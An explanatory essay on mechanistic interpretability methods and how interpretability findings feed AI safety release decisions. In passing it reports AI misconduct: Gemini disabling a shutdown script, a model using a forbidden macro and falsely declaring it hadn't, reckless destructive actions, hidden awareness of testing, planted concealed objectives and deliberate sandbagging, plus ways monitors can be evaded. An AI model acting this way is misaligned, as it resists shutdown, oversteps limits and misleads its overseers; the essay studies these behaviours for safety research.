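To find out how often papers discuss these gaps, one person coded ten papers on circuits, patching, autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. None had a section listing its identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without saying what else the claim required. Three mentioned caveats but didn't clearly separate the score from the claim. The other two, including one by Makelov and colleagues, were about how such scores can fail.

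Two people then independently coded 30 papers, using only the abstracts and basic details such as the venue and year. An abstract can't show whether a paper has a section on assumptions. Lin and Liu regard the absence of such sections in the 30 papers as their most robust result, but it adds almost nothing to the count from the first ten.

The coders also often disagreed. They agreed 57% of the time on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, with a kappa of 0.26 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed 77% of the time on whether it used a score in place of an assumption, with a kappa of 0.43. Either 19 or 26 of the 30 papers made that substitution, depending on how the disagreements are resolved. Lin and Liu argue that the low agreement supports their case, because clear disclosures would have been easy to code. But vague coding rules could also have caused the low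 agreement.

Some of the audit's judgements look harsh. Lin and Liu give the indirect-object paper no credit for a falsifiability test, although Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit failed their own hardest tests. Lin and Liu also fault the paper for not addressing a concern about parallel pathways that Makelov and colleagues published about a year later. The ten-paper audit is decent evidence that authors rarely list their assumptions in one place, but weaker evidence that they ignore them.

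Lin and Liu would require authors to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal and, if so, what strategy supports it. In the main text, authors would list each assumption, the evidence for it, what would count against it, and how the conclusions would change if it failed. For the indirect-object circuit, the list would have included the assumptions that the circuit contains every relevant pathway, that patching doesn't activate other pathways, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour. Readers could then have checked each later criticism against the list.

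Listing assumptions would take authors little work, and it might have prompted earlier tests of sparse autoencoders. Earlier papers had relied, without saying so, on the idea that a sparse autoencoder recovers the model's own list of features. Lin and Liu cite a 2025 study by Patrick Leask and colleagues that is hard to reconcile with this idea. It found that about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. But authors can list only the assumptions they have thought of, and they can list one without testing it. Lin and Liu accept that such sections could become boilerplate, and want reviewers to check them for substance.

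### Reviewing work after publication

Much of the useful criticism of a paper appears after publication, in forum comments, chat servers and private messages, where newcomers seldom find it. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* proposes collecting it on one platform, where people could also post failed replications, negative results and partial results that would never become papers. Users would debate guidelines there and revise them as evidence came in. The proposal is partly modeled on biology, where researchers agreed in 2001 on the minimum information that must be reported about microarray experiments, which measure the activity of many genes at once.

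The most distinctive part of the proposal is a record of which claims depend on which others. If someone showed that an assumption was false, the system would mark the claims that rest on it as doubtful and alert the people following those claims. The record would have been useful in October 2026, when Cammarata withdrew the original interpretation of the car circuit, because anyone could have seen which later claims relied on it. It would not have exposed the problem sooner, because nobody had yet run the check that revealed it.

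Reviewing also takes time and does little for a career. As an incentive, the proposal suggests a public profile that shows a person's reviews and replications, much as programmers build a reputation on Stack Overflow. The platform has no users yet, so nobody knows whether this would be enough. The proposal also warns that a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and presents its guidelines as one consideration among many.

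### Repeating the experiments

Other groups have started repeating published work. Second Look Research ran a fellowship in summer 2026 to replicate AI safety research. The fellows found incomplete code, settings that differed from those in the paper, and papers with no public code. The group now plans to rerun the experiments it has replicated whenever a new model comes out, at a cost of up to about $5,000 per paper. Some experiments become harder to repeat because newer models have been trained on descriptions of them and may recognise the test.

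AI agents could make replication much less work for researchers. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built a system that reads an interpretability paper along with its code and data, runs the code, and tries to reproduce the results. It also tests whether the findings hold for a new model or new inputs. They tried it on 30 pieces of research: ten human-written projects, ten attempts by an AI agent to replicate published papers, and ten agent projects on open-ended questions.

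Human experts using the same checklist found 87 failures. The system caught 67 of these and reported 51 that the experts had missed. Its agreement with the experts was above 80%, but fell to about 45% on average when it couldn't run the code. One agent had reported a correlation of 0.66 between a circuit's outputs and the model's. The system got 0.72 and traced the difference to the agent scoring only some of the examples, which a reader couldn't have known from the report alone.

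Over 90% of the projects had at least one failure in reproducibility, but many failures were missing software packages or arrays of the wrong shape, and agents wrote two-thirds of the projects. The 51 extra failures also call for some caution. The system ran three times and recorded a failure if any run reported one. If each run wrongly failed a sound item 5% of the time, independently of the others, the system would wrongly fail it about 14% of the time. The human experts were three of the paper's authors, and only one of them judged each project.

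Bai and colleagues warn that an agent replicating an established paper may also rely on a memorised conclusion instead of doing the work that should support it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) tested an agent on six circuit analyses that human researchers had already published. The agent's explanations seemed about as good as the experts', but a closer look revealed problems with using replication as the test. An expert's explanation is also a poor standard for judging an agent if it is incomplete, as the one for the indirect-object circuit was.

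Even a perfect replication tests only the result, not the inference drawn from it. Successful replications of Stander and colleagues' interventions, however many, would not have cast doubt on the coset account. A new experiment designed around a rival explanation exposed the problem.

### What outsiders can't check

Repeating tests of a closed model's internals requires its weights, whereas anyone with paid access can repeat tests of its behaviour. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. They used these tools to audit Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and reported that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

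The training directly rewards accurate reconstruction but not true descriptions, so other evidence is needed to show that the descriptions are right. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with other methods, and released their code and trained versions of the tools for popular open models. Outsiders can therefore test the method, but they can't repeat the findings about Claude, see how often a similar search found nothing, or run a control that the researchers left out.

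Repeating the work on an open model is only a partial substitute. When Nanda's group failed to reproduce some of the global-workspace results in Qwen, they couldn't tell whether the original claim was too broad, the replication had mistakes, or Qwen was a weaker model. A company could settle such questions by giving outside researchers supervised access to the weights, or by running experiments that outsiders specified in advance. It could also run a system like Bai and colleagues' internally, although outsiders would still have to trust the reported results.

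### Shared benchmarks

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Aaron Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, compares methods on four tasks and five models. One part tests how well methods find the components and connections that matter most for a task, and the other tests how well they find where a model stores a particular variable, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question.

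For circuits, MIB separately scores how well a circuit performs the task and how closely it matches the full model, which a single faithfulness score mixes together. For example, if a full model's logit difference is 3.0, someone looking for the parts that help with the task might prefer a circuit that scores 3.6, which may do better than the model because it leaves out heads that lower the right answer's score. But someone who wants to explain the model should prefer a circuit that scores 2.9, because it is closer to what the model does. MIB computes both scores over a range of circuit sizes, which makes it harder to score well by choosing a convenient size.

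Distributed alignment search did best at finding variables, and autoencoder features did no better than plain neurons. Results like these are valuable because everyone faces the same test, so a developer can't choose a weak baseline or a favourable ablation.

The methods that score best on MIB are those that agree most with its metric, and they may not be the ones that find the truth. Nobody knows the right answers for a real language model, so the benchmark's designers have to choose an ablation method for scoring circuits and propose the variables that methods should find. Distributed alignment search also optimises nearly the same score that MIB uses to judge it. Held-out prompts guard against overfitting to particular sentences, but they don't show that the model uses the proposed algorithm. Unless the rules limit flexibility, this kind of score could also reward very flexible maps, which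 Sutter and colleagues used to match algorithms to untrained networks. MIB does include one model with a planted circuit, but that test, like InterpBench, may favour methods that rely on patching.

### Judging a method by what it can do

Benchmarks compare methods but don't measure whether the best one is useful. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team made usefulness its main standard. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues explained that the team had given up on near-complete reverse-engineering of networks and would work directly on problems that matter for making artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well.

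The team starts with a goal it can't test yet, such as detecting whether a future model is secretly working against its developers. It then picks a proxy task, which it can measure on today's models and which should track progress towards the goal. Before accepting a proxy, researchers ask whether success on it would convince them that they had got closer to the goal. The task can test understanding, for example by having one group train a hidden aim into a model and another group try to discover it.

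Much of the team's argument comes from its own work on sparse autoencoders. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda said he hadn't learned much in the first half of 2024, when the team was trying to make autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately. Perfect reconstruction would have been meaningful, but nobody expected it, and nobody knew what researchers could do with a slightly smaller error. The team learned much more once it tested the autoencoders on practical tasks, where they often did worse than simpler methods.

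This experience also led the team to recommend trying the simplest methods first. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even after being asked to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning instead of studying its activations. Gemini seemed confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied.

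Changing the prompt tested a specific prediction, so the result is better evidence than the written reasoning alone. Still, the approach works best when a model writes down the considerations that drive its behaviour. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, which Anthropic published on December 3, 2026, Lindsey writes that it is becoming less safe to assume models do this. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and notes that OpenAI has reported a decline in how well people can monitor GPT-6 Astra through its written reasoning.

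Anthropic's team had long aimed to break networks into interpretable components and describe fully how they interact. Lindsey writes that over the past year the team has moved substantially towards work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misaligned intentions that a model doesn't express and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, while continuing basic research on how models think and generalise.

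The two companies have similar priorities for somewhat different reasons. Google DeepMind's team emphasised how little its earlier measurements had taught it, while Lindsey emphasises the growing need for investigations, including of incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions. They also work differently. According to the Google DeepMind team, Lindsey's group explores freely, uses objective tasks mostly to validate its findings, and is unusually successful at this.

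Investigating a real incident is a harder test than most proxy tasks because researchers have no known answer to check against. When they train a hidden aim into a model, they can check whether an auditor found it. They can't look up what a model was "thinking" during a real incident, but they can test whether an explanation predicts what the model does when they change the circumstances.

### Objections to proxy tasks

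The more people optimise a measure, the less reliably it may track what they care about, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Nanda, Engels and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". Suppose 90 of the 100 lies in a benchmark come with such an admission, so the detector catches 90%. If a later model makes an admission in only 5 of 100 lies, the detector catches 5% of them, even though its benchmark score is still 90%.

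The team advises researchers to keep looking for ways their proxy could diverge from the goal, to test it on different data, and to replace it if it stops tracking the goal. This should catch divergences that show up in current models, but not one that first appears in a future model, which is the case the proxy was supposed to prepare for. Reconstruction scores had the same weakness, since they were also a convenient proxy for something harder to measure. Proxy tasks improve on them mainly because people can argue about whether catching lies in a benchmark resembles catching them in practice, whereas few people have intuitions about reconstruction error.

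A method can also succeed when the explanation behind it is wrong, as the patches through dormant pathways did. This is an immediate problem for a team that wants to know why a model did something, though it may not affect a team that only wants to control the output until conditions change. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* partly addresses the problem by separating contributions to methods, which need comparisons with baselines, from contributions to understanding, which need non-trivial predictions that could turn out false. The standard for understanding is close to what Olah and colleagues wanted in 2020, so the pragmatic approach leaves the older problem of choosing between explanations largely unchanged.

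*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* argues that usefulness also needs a definition, in reply to people who think practical success makes standards unnecessary. If a model "steers well" on one benchmark, its developers still have to decide which failures count and whether the test resembles real use.

Others worry that the approach will discourage important discoveries. One reader of the Google DeepMind post argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their work would change the world, and would have found little if they had pursued only plans with a clear payoff within ten years. The reader was mostly criticizing other parts of AI safety research, and considered the Google DeepMind team more principled. The team accepts that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of it there should be. But they think too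 many researchers are already drawn to work driven by curiosity. They suggest exploring for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then looking for an objective task that confirms the insight. A researcher who has found none can extend the period only once.

The field's history gives some support to both sides. The study of curve detectors and Cammarata's recent work on neurons each took months, so a strict two-week limit might have ended either project. But close examination also produced the disputed reading of the car circuit, and an early test of that reading would have been quick and compatible with curiosity.

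### Is the whole programme worth it?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks the field should have changed course long ago. Hendrycks left interpretability out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 research agenda, and called the outcome entirely foreseeable when Google DeepMind changed direction. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that large networks are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, and that people shouldn't expect a short account of the parts to explain how the whole behaves. They would rather study high-level patterns in a model's activations.

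Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, defends the field against similar arguments without naming Hendrycks. Potts argues that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up on understanding. This shows that the attempt isn't hopeless, but it doesn't show that the explanations will be short enough to use. Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument is much weaker against partial explanations, such as why a model gave a particular wrong answer, because these may involve only a small part of the network.

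Potts also lists practical benefits. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used their visualisations to improve an image classifier, and the discovery of induction heads helped other researchers design new kinds of language model. Potts also counts informal study of how networks behave as interpretability, including the research that led to better ways of encoding each word's position. By that definition the field has been useful, but Hendrycks could accept most of these examples and still think that tracing circuits is a poor use of research effort.

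Potts conceded in August 2025 that interpretability had not yet produced a safety success, although Google DeepMind's team has since cited the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as one. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became excessively flattering that year, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, worked out the causes informally and fixed it through training and a new system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody analysed the model's circuits or activations. If Potts's livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely on large teams of people and AI systems trying to make the model misbehave, and would invest in interpretability for when those tests stop working.

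## What happens when a safety decision rests on a finding?

The behavioural tests that Potts would rely on for now can mislead, because a language model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than it would with real users. Researchers can discount responses in which the model writes that it seems to be in a test, but not those in which it notices and doesn't write so. Since 2025, Anthropic has looked inside its Claude models for this unstated awareness before releasing them, so interpretability findings are now part of the evidence behind release decisions.

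### Suppressing awareness of a test

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes what the company believed was the first such audit of a leading model. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer and compared an early version of the model with the final one. Several features for fake or fictional content were among the ten that had strengthened most on prompts that tempt a model to misbehave.

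The researchers then used 100 invented scenarios. In one, the model has been sharing a company's techniques with students and gets a chance to delete the evidence while logging is off. They chose 14 directions that might represent awareness of testing. Ten were autoencoder features, and the other four came from pairs of prompts, such as one describing an AI "undergoing testing" and one describing an AI "having a conversation with a user". They suppressed each direction by steering the activations the opposite way at every token.

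| What the researchers suppressed | Responses that mention a test | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Over 80% | 0% |
| Directions linked to testing | Significantly fewer, for every direction | Mostly 0% to 5%, at most 8% to 9% |
| Ten random autoencoder features | Fewer, but a smaller drop | 0% |

The last row is the essential control because it makes it less likely that any strong disturbance would have caused the misbehaviour. But the 8% to 9% is the largest effect among 14 directions, not a typical one. The researchers gave all the autoencoder features the same strength but didn't match the four prompt-based directions to that strength, so the control is weaker for those four.

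Ten controls are also very few. A direction that beats all ten has a p-value of 1/11, or about 0.09, by the formula for comparing a trained network with random ones. The evidence is stronger than this p-value implies, because several of the chosen directions had an effect and none of the random ones did.

Even a perfect random control wouldn't show what the suppressed directions represent. The feature for fake or suspicious content also promotes the word "fraud", so suppressing it might make the model less alert to wrongdoing rather than less aware of testing. One transcript is evidence against this explanation, because the model, with the feature suppressed, used user data marked "DO NOT USE" for training and still wrote that this violated the policy. Anthropic couldn't rule out that some directions mix awareness of testing with ethical behaviour, but thought it unlikely because the paired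 prompts don't mention good or bad conduct.

The effect also varied between tests. Suppression led to one or a few misaligned actions in 50 research-sabotage scenarios and none in a financial-crime test. To see whether the features matter when nobody intervenes, the researchers collected 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the features predicted misalignment better than chance, but only weakly.

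Anthropic concluded that awareness of testing explained part of Sonnet 4.5's good behavioural scores, which made those scores weaker evidence of safety. It released the model anyway, citing the "preponderance of the evidence". One reassuring comparison was that Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less with this awareness suppressed than the earlier Claude Sonnet 4 did without any intervention (about 11%).

### Choosing a harder control

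Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) show in *SteerCheck* that random directions, which are nearly perpendicular to most useful ones, are easy to beat. They took a direction meant to make the open model Qwen3-14B less sycophantic and compared it with three kinds of controls, 320 of each. They adjusted the strength of every direction so that all of them disturbed the model's output on unrelated prompts by about the same amount.

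| Control | Typical similarity to the real direction | Controls with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 0.01 | 0 of 320 |
| Random mixtures of the eight directions in which activations vary most | 0.34 | 0 of 320 |
| Directions built from the same examples, with the labels swapped in random pairs | 0.58 | 4 of 320 |

The similarities are standard deviations of the cosine. At a strict threshold of 1%, after correction for multiple tests, the real direction's average effect passed the first two comparisons but narrowly failed the third.

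The effect may still have something to do with sycophancy, because swapping labels at random often rebuilds much of the original direction, and all four controls that beat the original had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. Luo and colleagues therefore recommend publishing how similar the controls are to the direction under test. Without those figures, readers can't tell whether a direction failed because its effect was unspecific or because the control was nearly the same direction.

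In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used control directions that were closer to the ones it was studying. It built them from pairs of sentences unrelated to testing, such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". In automated audits, where another AI model sets up scenarios and grades the responses, only one of four directions for awareness of testing raised misaligned behaviour much more than these controls did. The increase was mostly in cooperation with harmful requests. In three more specific tests, including one for blackmail, misbehaviour stayed near zero.

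The researchers also checked whether suppression had worked. In the blackmail test, it almost eliminated written mentions of testing, but using another tool, they still found fairly high rates of awareness that the model didn't write down. The misbehaviour rate under suppression is therefore not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave with real users. It could be too low, because some awareness remains, or too high, because the intervention also disturbs other things.

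### Turning activations into text

The tool that found the remaining awareness was a natural language autoencoder, the pair of models that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained to describe an activation in words and rebuild it from the description. The Opus 4.6 system card calls it an "activation oracle", and the full account of the method followed three months after the model's release. Both models start as copies of the language model under study. If h is the original activation, here the whole list of numbers at one token, and ĥ the reconstruction, training minimises the average of

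‖h − ĥ‖²

The score is

variance explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

Guessing the mean activation every time scores 0 and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The versions in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Neither copy produces anything useful at first, so the researchers start by training both on summaries. To get these, they give Claude Opus 4.5 a piece of text and ask what a language model must be "thinking about" when the text breaks off. This training keeps the later descriptions readable, but it also teaches the tool to write plausible accounts of a model's thoughts before it can reconstruct activations well. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this step introduces unknown biases.

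The two copies could also develop a private code, in which the wording carries information that a human reader can't see. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

Invented content is a more serious problem. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the tool named a source that the passage never mentions. False claims about the input were common, and further training didn't make them much rarer. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. Deleting a true claim tended to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use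 for checking individual claims.

Researchers can measure these errors because they have the input text and can look up what it contains. They have no such record of what a model believes or intends, which is what an auditor wants to know. A language model can also infer things that the activation doesn't contain, whereas a linear probe is much less able to do so.

### Independent checks

Anthropic's researchers therefore treated the descriptions as hypotheses and tested them in other ways:

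| Behaviour in Opus 4.6 | What the descriptions suggested | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An early version answered some English prompts in Russian or other languages | The model had inferred that the user's first language was Russian | Changing "vodka" to "champagne" didn't stop it, and researchers later found faulty training examples |
| It reported a tool's result as 491 when the tool had returned 492 | The model had worked out 491 in advance, and associated the false report with deception | An attribution graph showed it drawing on its own earlier calculation |
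| It kept answering 48 after calculating 24 | The model had memorised 48 as the answer | An attribution graph pointed to the same cause, and training had rewarded the wrong answer |

The language case is the most convincing. The descriptions led researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a translated prompt with a reply in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples. A plausible but false description of the model's thoughts would have been unlikely to lead them to those examples.

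The tool case shows how a safety conclusion can go wrong. Anthropic first found active features related to deception, and the text descriptions also mentioned deception. Someone who stopped there could have reported that two methods showed Claude planning to lie. But both methods read the same activations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The signs of deception appeared only once the model was giving the wrong report. Together with the attribution graph, this suggests that the model relied on its own arithmetic and then registered that its report was false. The researchers concluded that it had not set out to deceive, although the report was misleading.

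They couldn't check beliefs about testing so directly, so they sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response as aware if any of the descriptions referred to a test. This rule works only if false alarms are very rare. If each description had a 1% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, the rule would count about 39% of unaware responses as aware.

The tool flagged 2 of 50 real conversations about ordinary coding, and both were about designing tests. By comparison, it flagged more than 5% of responses in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in writing. With only 50 conversations, though, the true rate in ordinary coding could plausibly be as high as 14%, so small differences between that rate and the evaluation rates mean little.

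Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also changed how likely the model should be to suspect a test. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered measured awareness or left it unchanged in all 11 evaluations they tried, although some differences were within the noise. Steering the model towards awareness raised it, but this is weaker evidence because adding a "testing" direction to the activations should make an accurate reader mention testing whether or not the model believes it is being tested. The team claims only that the measure moves in the right direction, so a score of 20% doesn't mean that the model suspects a test 20% of the time.

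The measure can also miss obvious cases. In the blackmail test, it found less awareness than the model had expressed in writing, apparently because the 50 tokens seldom included the relevant sentence. But even the descriptions of tokens next to such a sentence didn't mention it.

Separate behavioural evidence supports the general finding. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that Opus 4.6 mentioned being in a test in 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for two earlier Claude models, even though it was better than either at recognising tests. When asked which of two conversations was a test, it was right 80% of the time.

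Apollo Research, an independent safety organisation, also tested Opus 4.6 and decided not to give a formal assessment. It found no egregious misalignment, but the model mentioned testing so often that Apollo didn't think the results were much evidence either way. Anthropic included this in the system card, with a statement that Apollo's testing shouldn't count for or against the model.

### Internal evidence in later models

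Later audits used internal evidence to interpret misconduct that people had already seen. When Anthropic audited Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, it found that the model had used a macro, a kind of reusable shortcut in code, after being told not to, and had added a line declaring that it hadn't used one. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the text descriptions suggested that the model was thinking about how to mislead a grader, although its written output contained no such reasoning.

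Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Interpretability analyses indicate that the model is aware, while acting, that these actions are transgressive. If that is right, teaching it which actions are forbidden won't be enough to prevent them. But the claim doesn't address why the model acts. As with the wrong tool report, a representation of wrongdoing can accompany an action without causing it.

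The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from later in 2026, raises Anthropic's estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. The internal evidence gathered before release had not been strong enough to keep the estimate at "very low".

### Searching for a planted objective

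In all these cases, nobody knows how many problems the audits missed. One way to find out is to plant a problem and see whether auditors find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2025 in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to do whatever it predicted a reward model would score highly. A reward model is a program that grades answers during training, and it can have faults that another model learns to exploit.

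Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how the planting worked in the version they used, based on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model was first trained on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases of reward models. Some were harmless, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and others were dangerous, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so.

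Marks and colleagues gave the model to four teams that didn't know its objective. Three teams found it using the training data, autoencoder features and behavioural tests. The fourth could only converse with the model and didn't find it. An audit can therefore succeed, but with three successes in four attempts, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The teams also had different access, and the exercise couldn't measure false alarms because the only model tested had a real problem.

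Later in 2025, Trenton Bricken and colleagues built an AI agent to investigate the same model. A single investigation found the underlying cause 13% of the time, and combining the results of many investigations raised this to 42%. The agent could succeed with an autoencoder trained on the documents about the fictional study, but failed with one trained on other text.

In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave a newer agent their text descriptions. The agent could now find the cause in some investigations without access to the training data, whereas sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help in any condition they tried. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and found descriptions that linked the chocolate to known biases of reward models.

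The success depended on choosing the right layer. The researchers read activations from just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. At a layer two-thirds of the way through, the descriptions mentioned individual biases but not the idea that connected them. An auditor of a new model wouldn't know which layer to read. The version for Opus 4.6 that the paper evaluates also reads from two-thirds of the way through, so it might miss a similar objective, although the best layer could differ between models.

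*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a harder game that included innocent models. One team altered five models, some of which deliberately underperformed in certain conditions, and another team tried to identify those but couldn't do so reliably. Probes and other internal methods showed some promise, but the first team could train models in ways that misled them. Training a model on one correct demonstration restored the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the innocent models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been underperforming deliberately.

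Planted objectives could be easier to find than natural ones. Marks's model was trained on documents that named and explained its motive, so any tool that searches for words could find the phrase "reward model bias". A goal that develops gradually during ordinary training might have no name and no document describing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the related concern that a model may be unable to put some information into words at all. For example, a model with a planted backdoor, which is a hidden response to a secret trigger, may not be able to describe the trigger even if another method can detect it.

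On the other hand, the planted model was trained to conceal its motive, and many natural faults involve no concealment. The tool helped to explain one natural fault, the unexpected Russian replies. But people had already noticed the replies and used the tool only to find the cause. Success in such cases doesn't show how often the tool would reveal a problem that nobody had noticed.

### What a clean result is worth

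Suppose that 5% of models like the one under audit have a dangerous hidden objective, and that an audit wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 50 are dangerous and 950 are safe. The value of a clean result then depends on the detection rate, which is the share of dangerous models that the audit flags:

| | Audit detects 70% | Audit detects 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models with a clean result | 15 | 45 |
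| Safe models with a clean result | 855 | 855 |
| Chance that a model with a clean result is dangerous | 15/870, or 1.7% | 45/900, or 5% |
| Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | 35/130, or 27% | 5/100, or 5% |

In the second column, the audit flags dangerous and safe models equally often, so neither result provides any information. The general formula for a clean result is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

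where p is the probability before the audit, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. If Bricken and colleagues' 13% were the right detection rate, a clean result would lower the probability from 5% to only 4.8%. At 42%, it would fall to 3.3%.

An auditor who doesn't know the detection rate can't assume the better column applies. Someone who thinks 70% and 10% are equally likely should use the average, 40%, which gives 3.4%. Even this assumes that the method detects the most dangerous models as easily as the others. If those models are better at hiding, the average overstates the detection rate for them.

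The Sonnet 4.5 audit found no features for deception or secrecy among those that had strengthened in training. Anthropic called the experiments "far from airtight" and wrote that this didn't rule out strategic deception. That caution was justified, because the company had no measured detection rate for a model like Sonnet 4.5.

### How much evidence each decision needs

The same finding can be good enough for one decision and far too weak for another:

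| Decision | What the evidence must show | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Start an investigation | A flag makes a problem noticeably more likely | Some wasted staff time, if the flag was false |
| Support a release | The result survives controls and agrees with other kinds of evidence | A harmful release, or the needless delay of a safe model |
| Rule out a danger | The method would almost certainly have found the problem | Misplaced confidence, and possibly weaker safeguards |

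An audit with a 70% detection rate is very useful for starting investigations. In the example above, about 73% of its flags would be false, but checking a flag may take only a few days. The text descriptions that led researchers to the faulty training data were clearly useful enough for this purpose, even though many of their details were invented.

Ruling out a danger is much harder. For one clean result to lower the probability from 5% to 0.1%, the audit would need a detection rate of about 98.3%, given the same false-alarm rate. To show with 95% confidence that the audit had reached that rate, researchers would have to plant about 175 hidden objectives and find every one. The planted objectives would also have to resemble any that might arise naturally, and nobody knows how to guarantee that.

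A release decision is usually between these extremes because it draws on several kinds of evidence. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Mythos Preview, considers how people use the model, experience with earlier models, monitoring during training, and whether the model could keep secrets or reason without revealing it. An internal finding can matter without being decisive. But "preponderance of the evidence" doesn't specify how much each item counts, so outsiders can't tell what result would have stopped a release.

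For dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, Anthropic sets clearer rules. A "rule-out" test can show that a model falls below a capability threshold, while a "rule-in" test is meant to show that it has crossed it. If a model does too well on a rule-out test, the test no longer shows that the model is below the threshold, but the model hasn't necessarily crossed it. Audits of internals could follow the same principle. If an audit found a suspicious feature, a good behavioural score would no longer be reassuring, but the feature wouldn't prove that the model is dangerous. A search that found nothing would be reassuring only if the method had a known detection rate.

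### Combining imperfect tests

A weak test can still be valuable if it makes different mistakes from the tests already in use. Suppose a behavioural test and an internal audit each detect 70% of dangerous models, each wrongly flag 10% of safe ones, and make their errors independently. One clean result lowers the probability that a model is dangerous from 5% to 1.7%, and two lower it to about 0.6%. If both tests miss the same dangerous models and flag the same safe ones, the second clean result adds nothing.

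Internal measures are probably partly independent of a model's behaviour, because a model that recognises a test can change how it behaves but may not be able to remove the signs of recognition from its activations. In Opus 4.6, the internal measure detected test awareness in several evaluations where the written responses showed none. Developers can use this result to decide which scores to trust less and which scenarios to make more realistic, though it doesn't show how the model would behave outside a test.

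Behavioural tests can also correct internal ones. For example, an auditor who reads "deceptive" in a description can change the prompt and see whether the model still misreports the result. Barez and colleagues argue for combining the two kinds of evidence, because safety measures based only on behaviour can fail against a model that deceives its developers.

The internal measure could lose its independence if developers use it as a training target. A model trained until a "deception" feature stops firing might have become honest, or it might represent deception in a way that the feature no longer detects. The measure would show no deception in either case. Developers who want to use internal tests as evidence therefore need to keep at least some of them out of training, much as they hold back benchmark questions.
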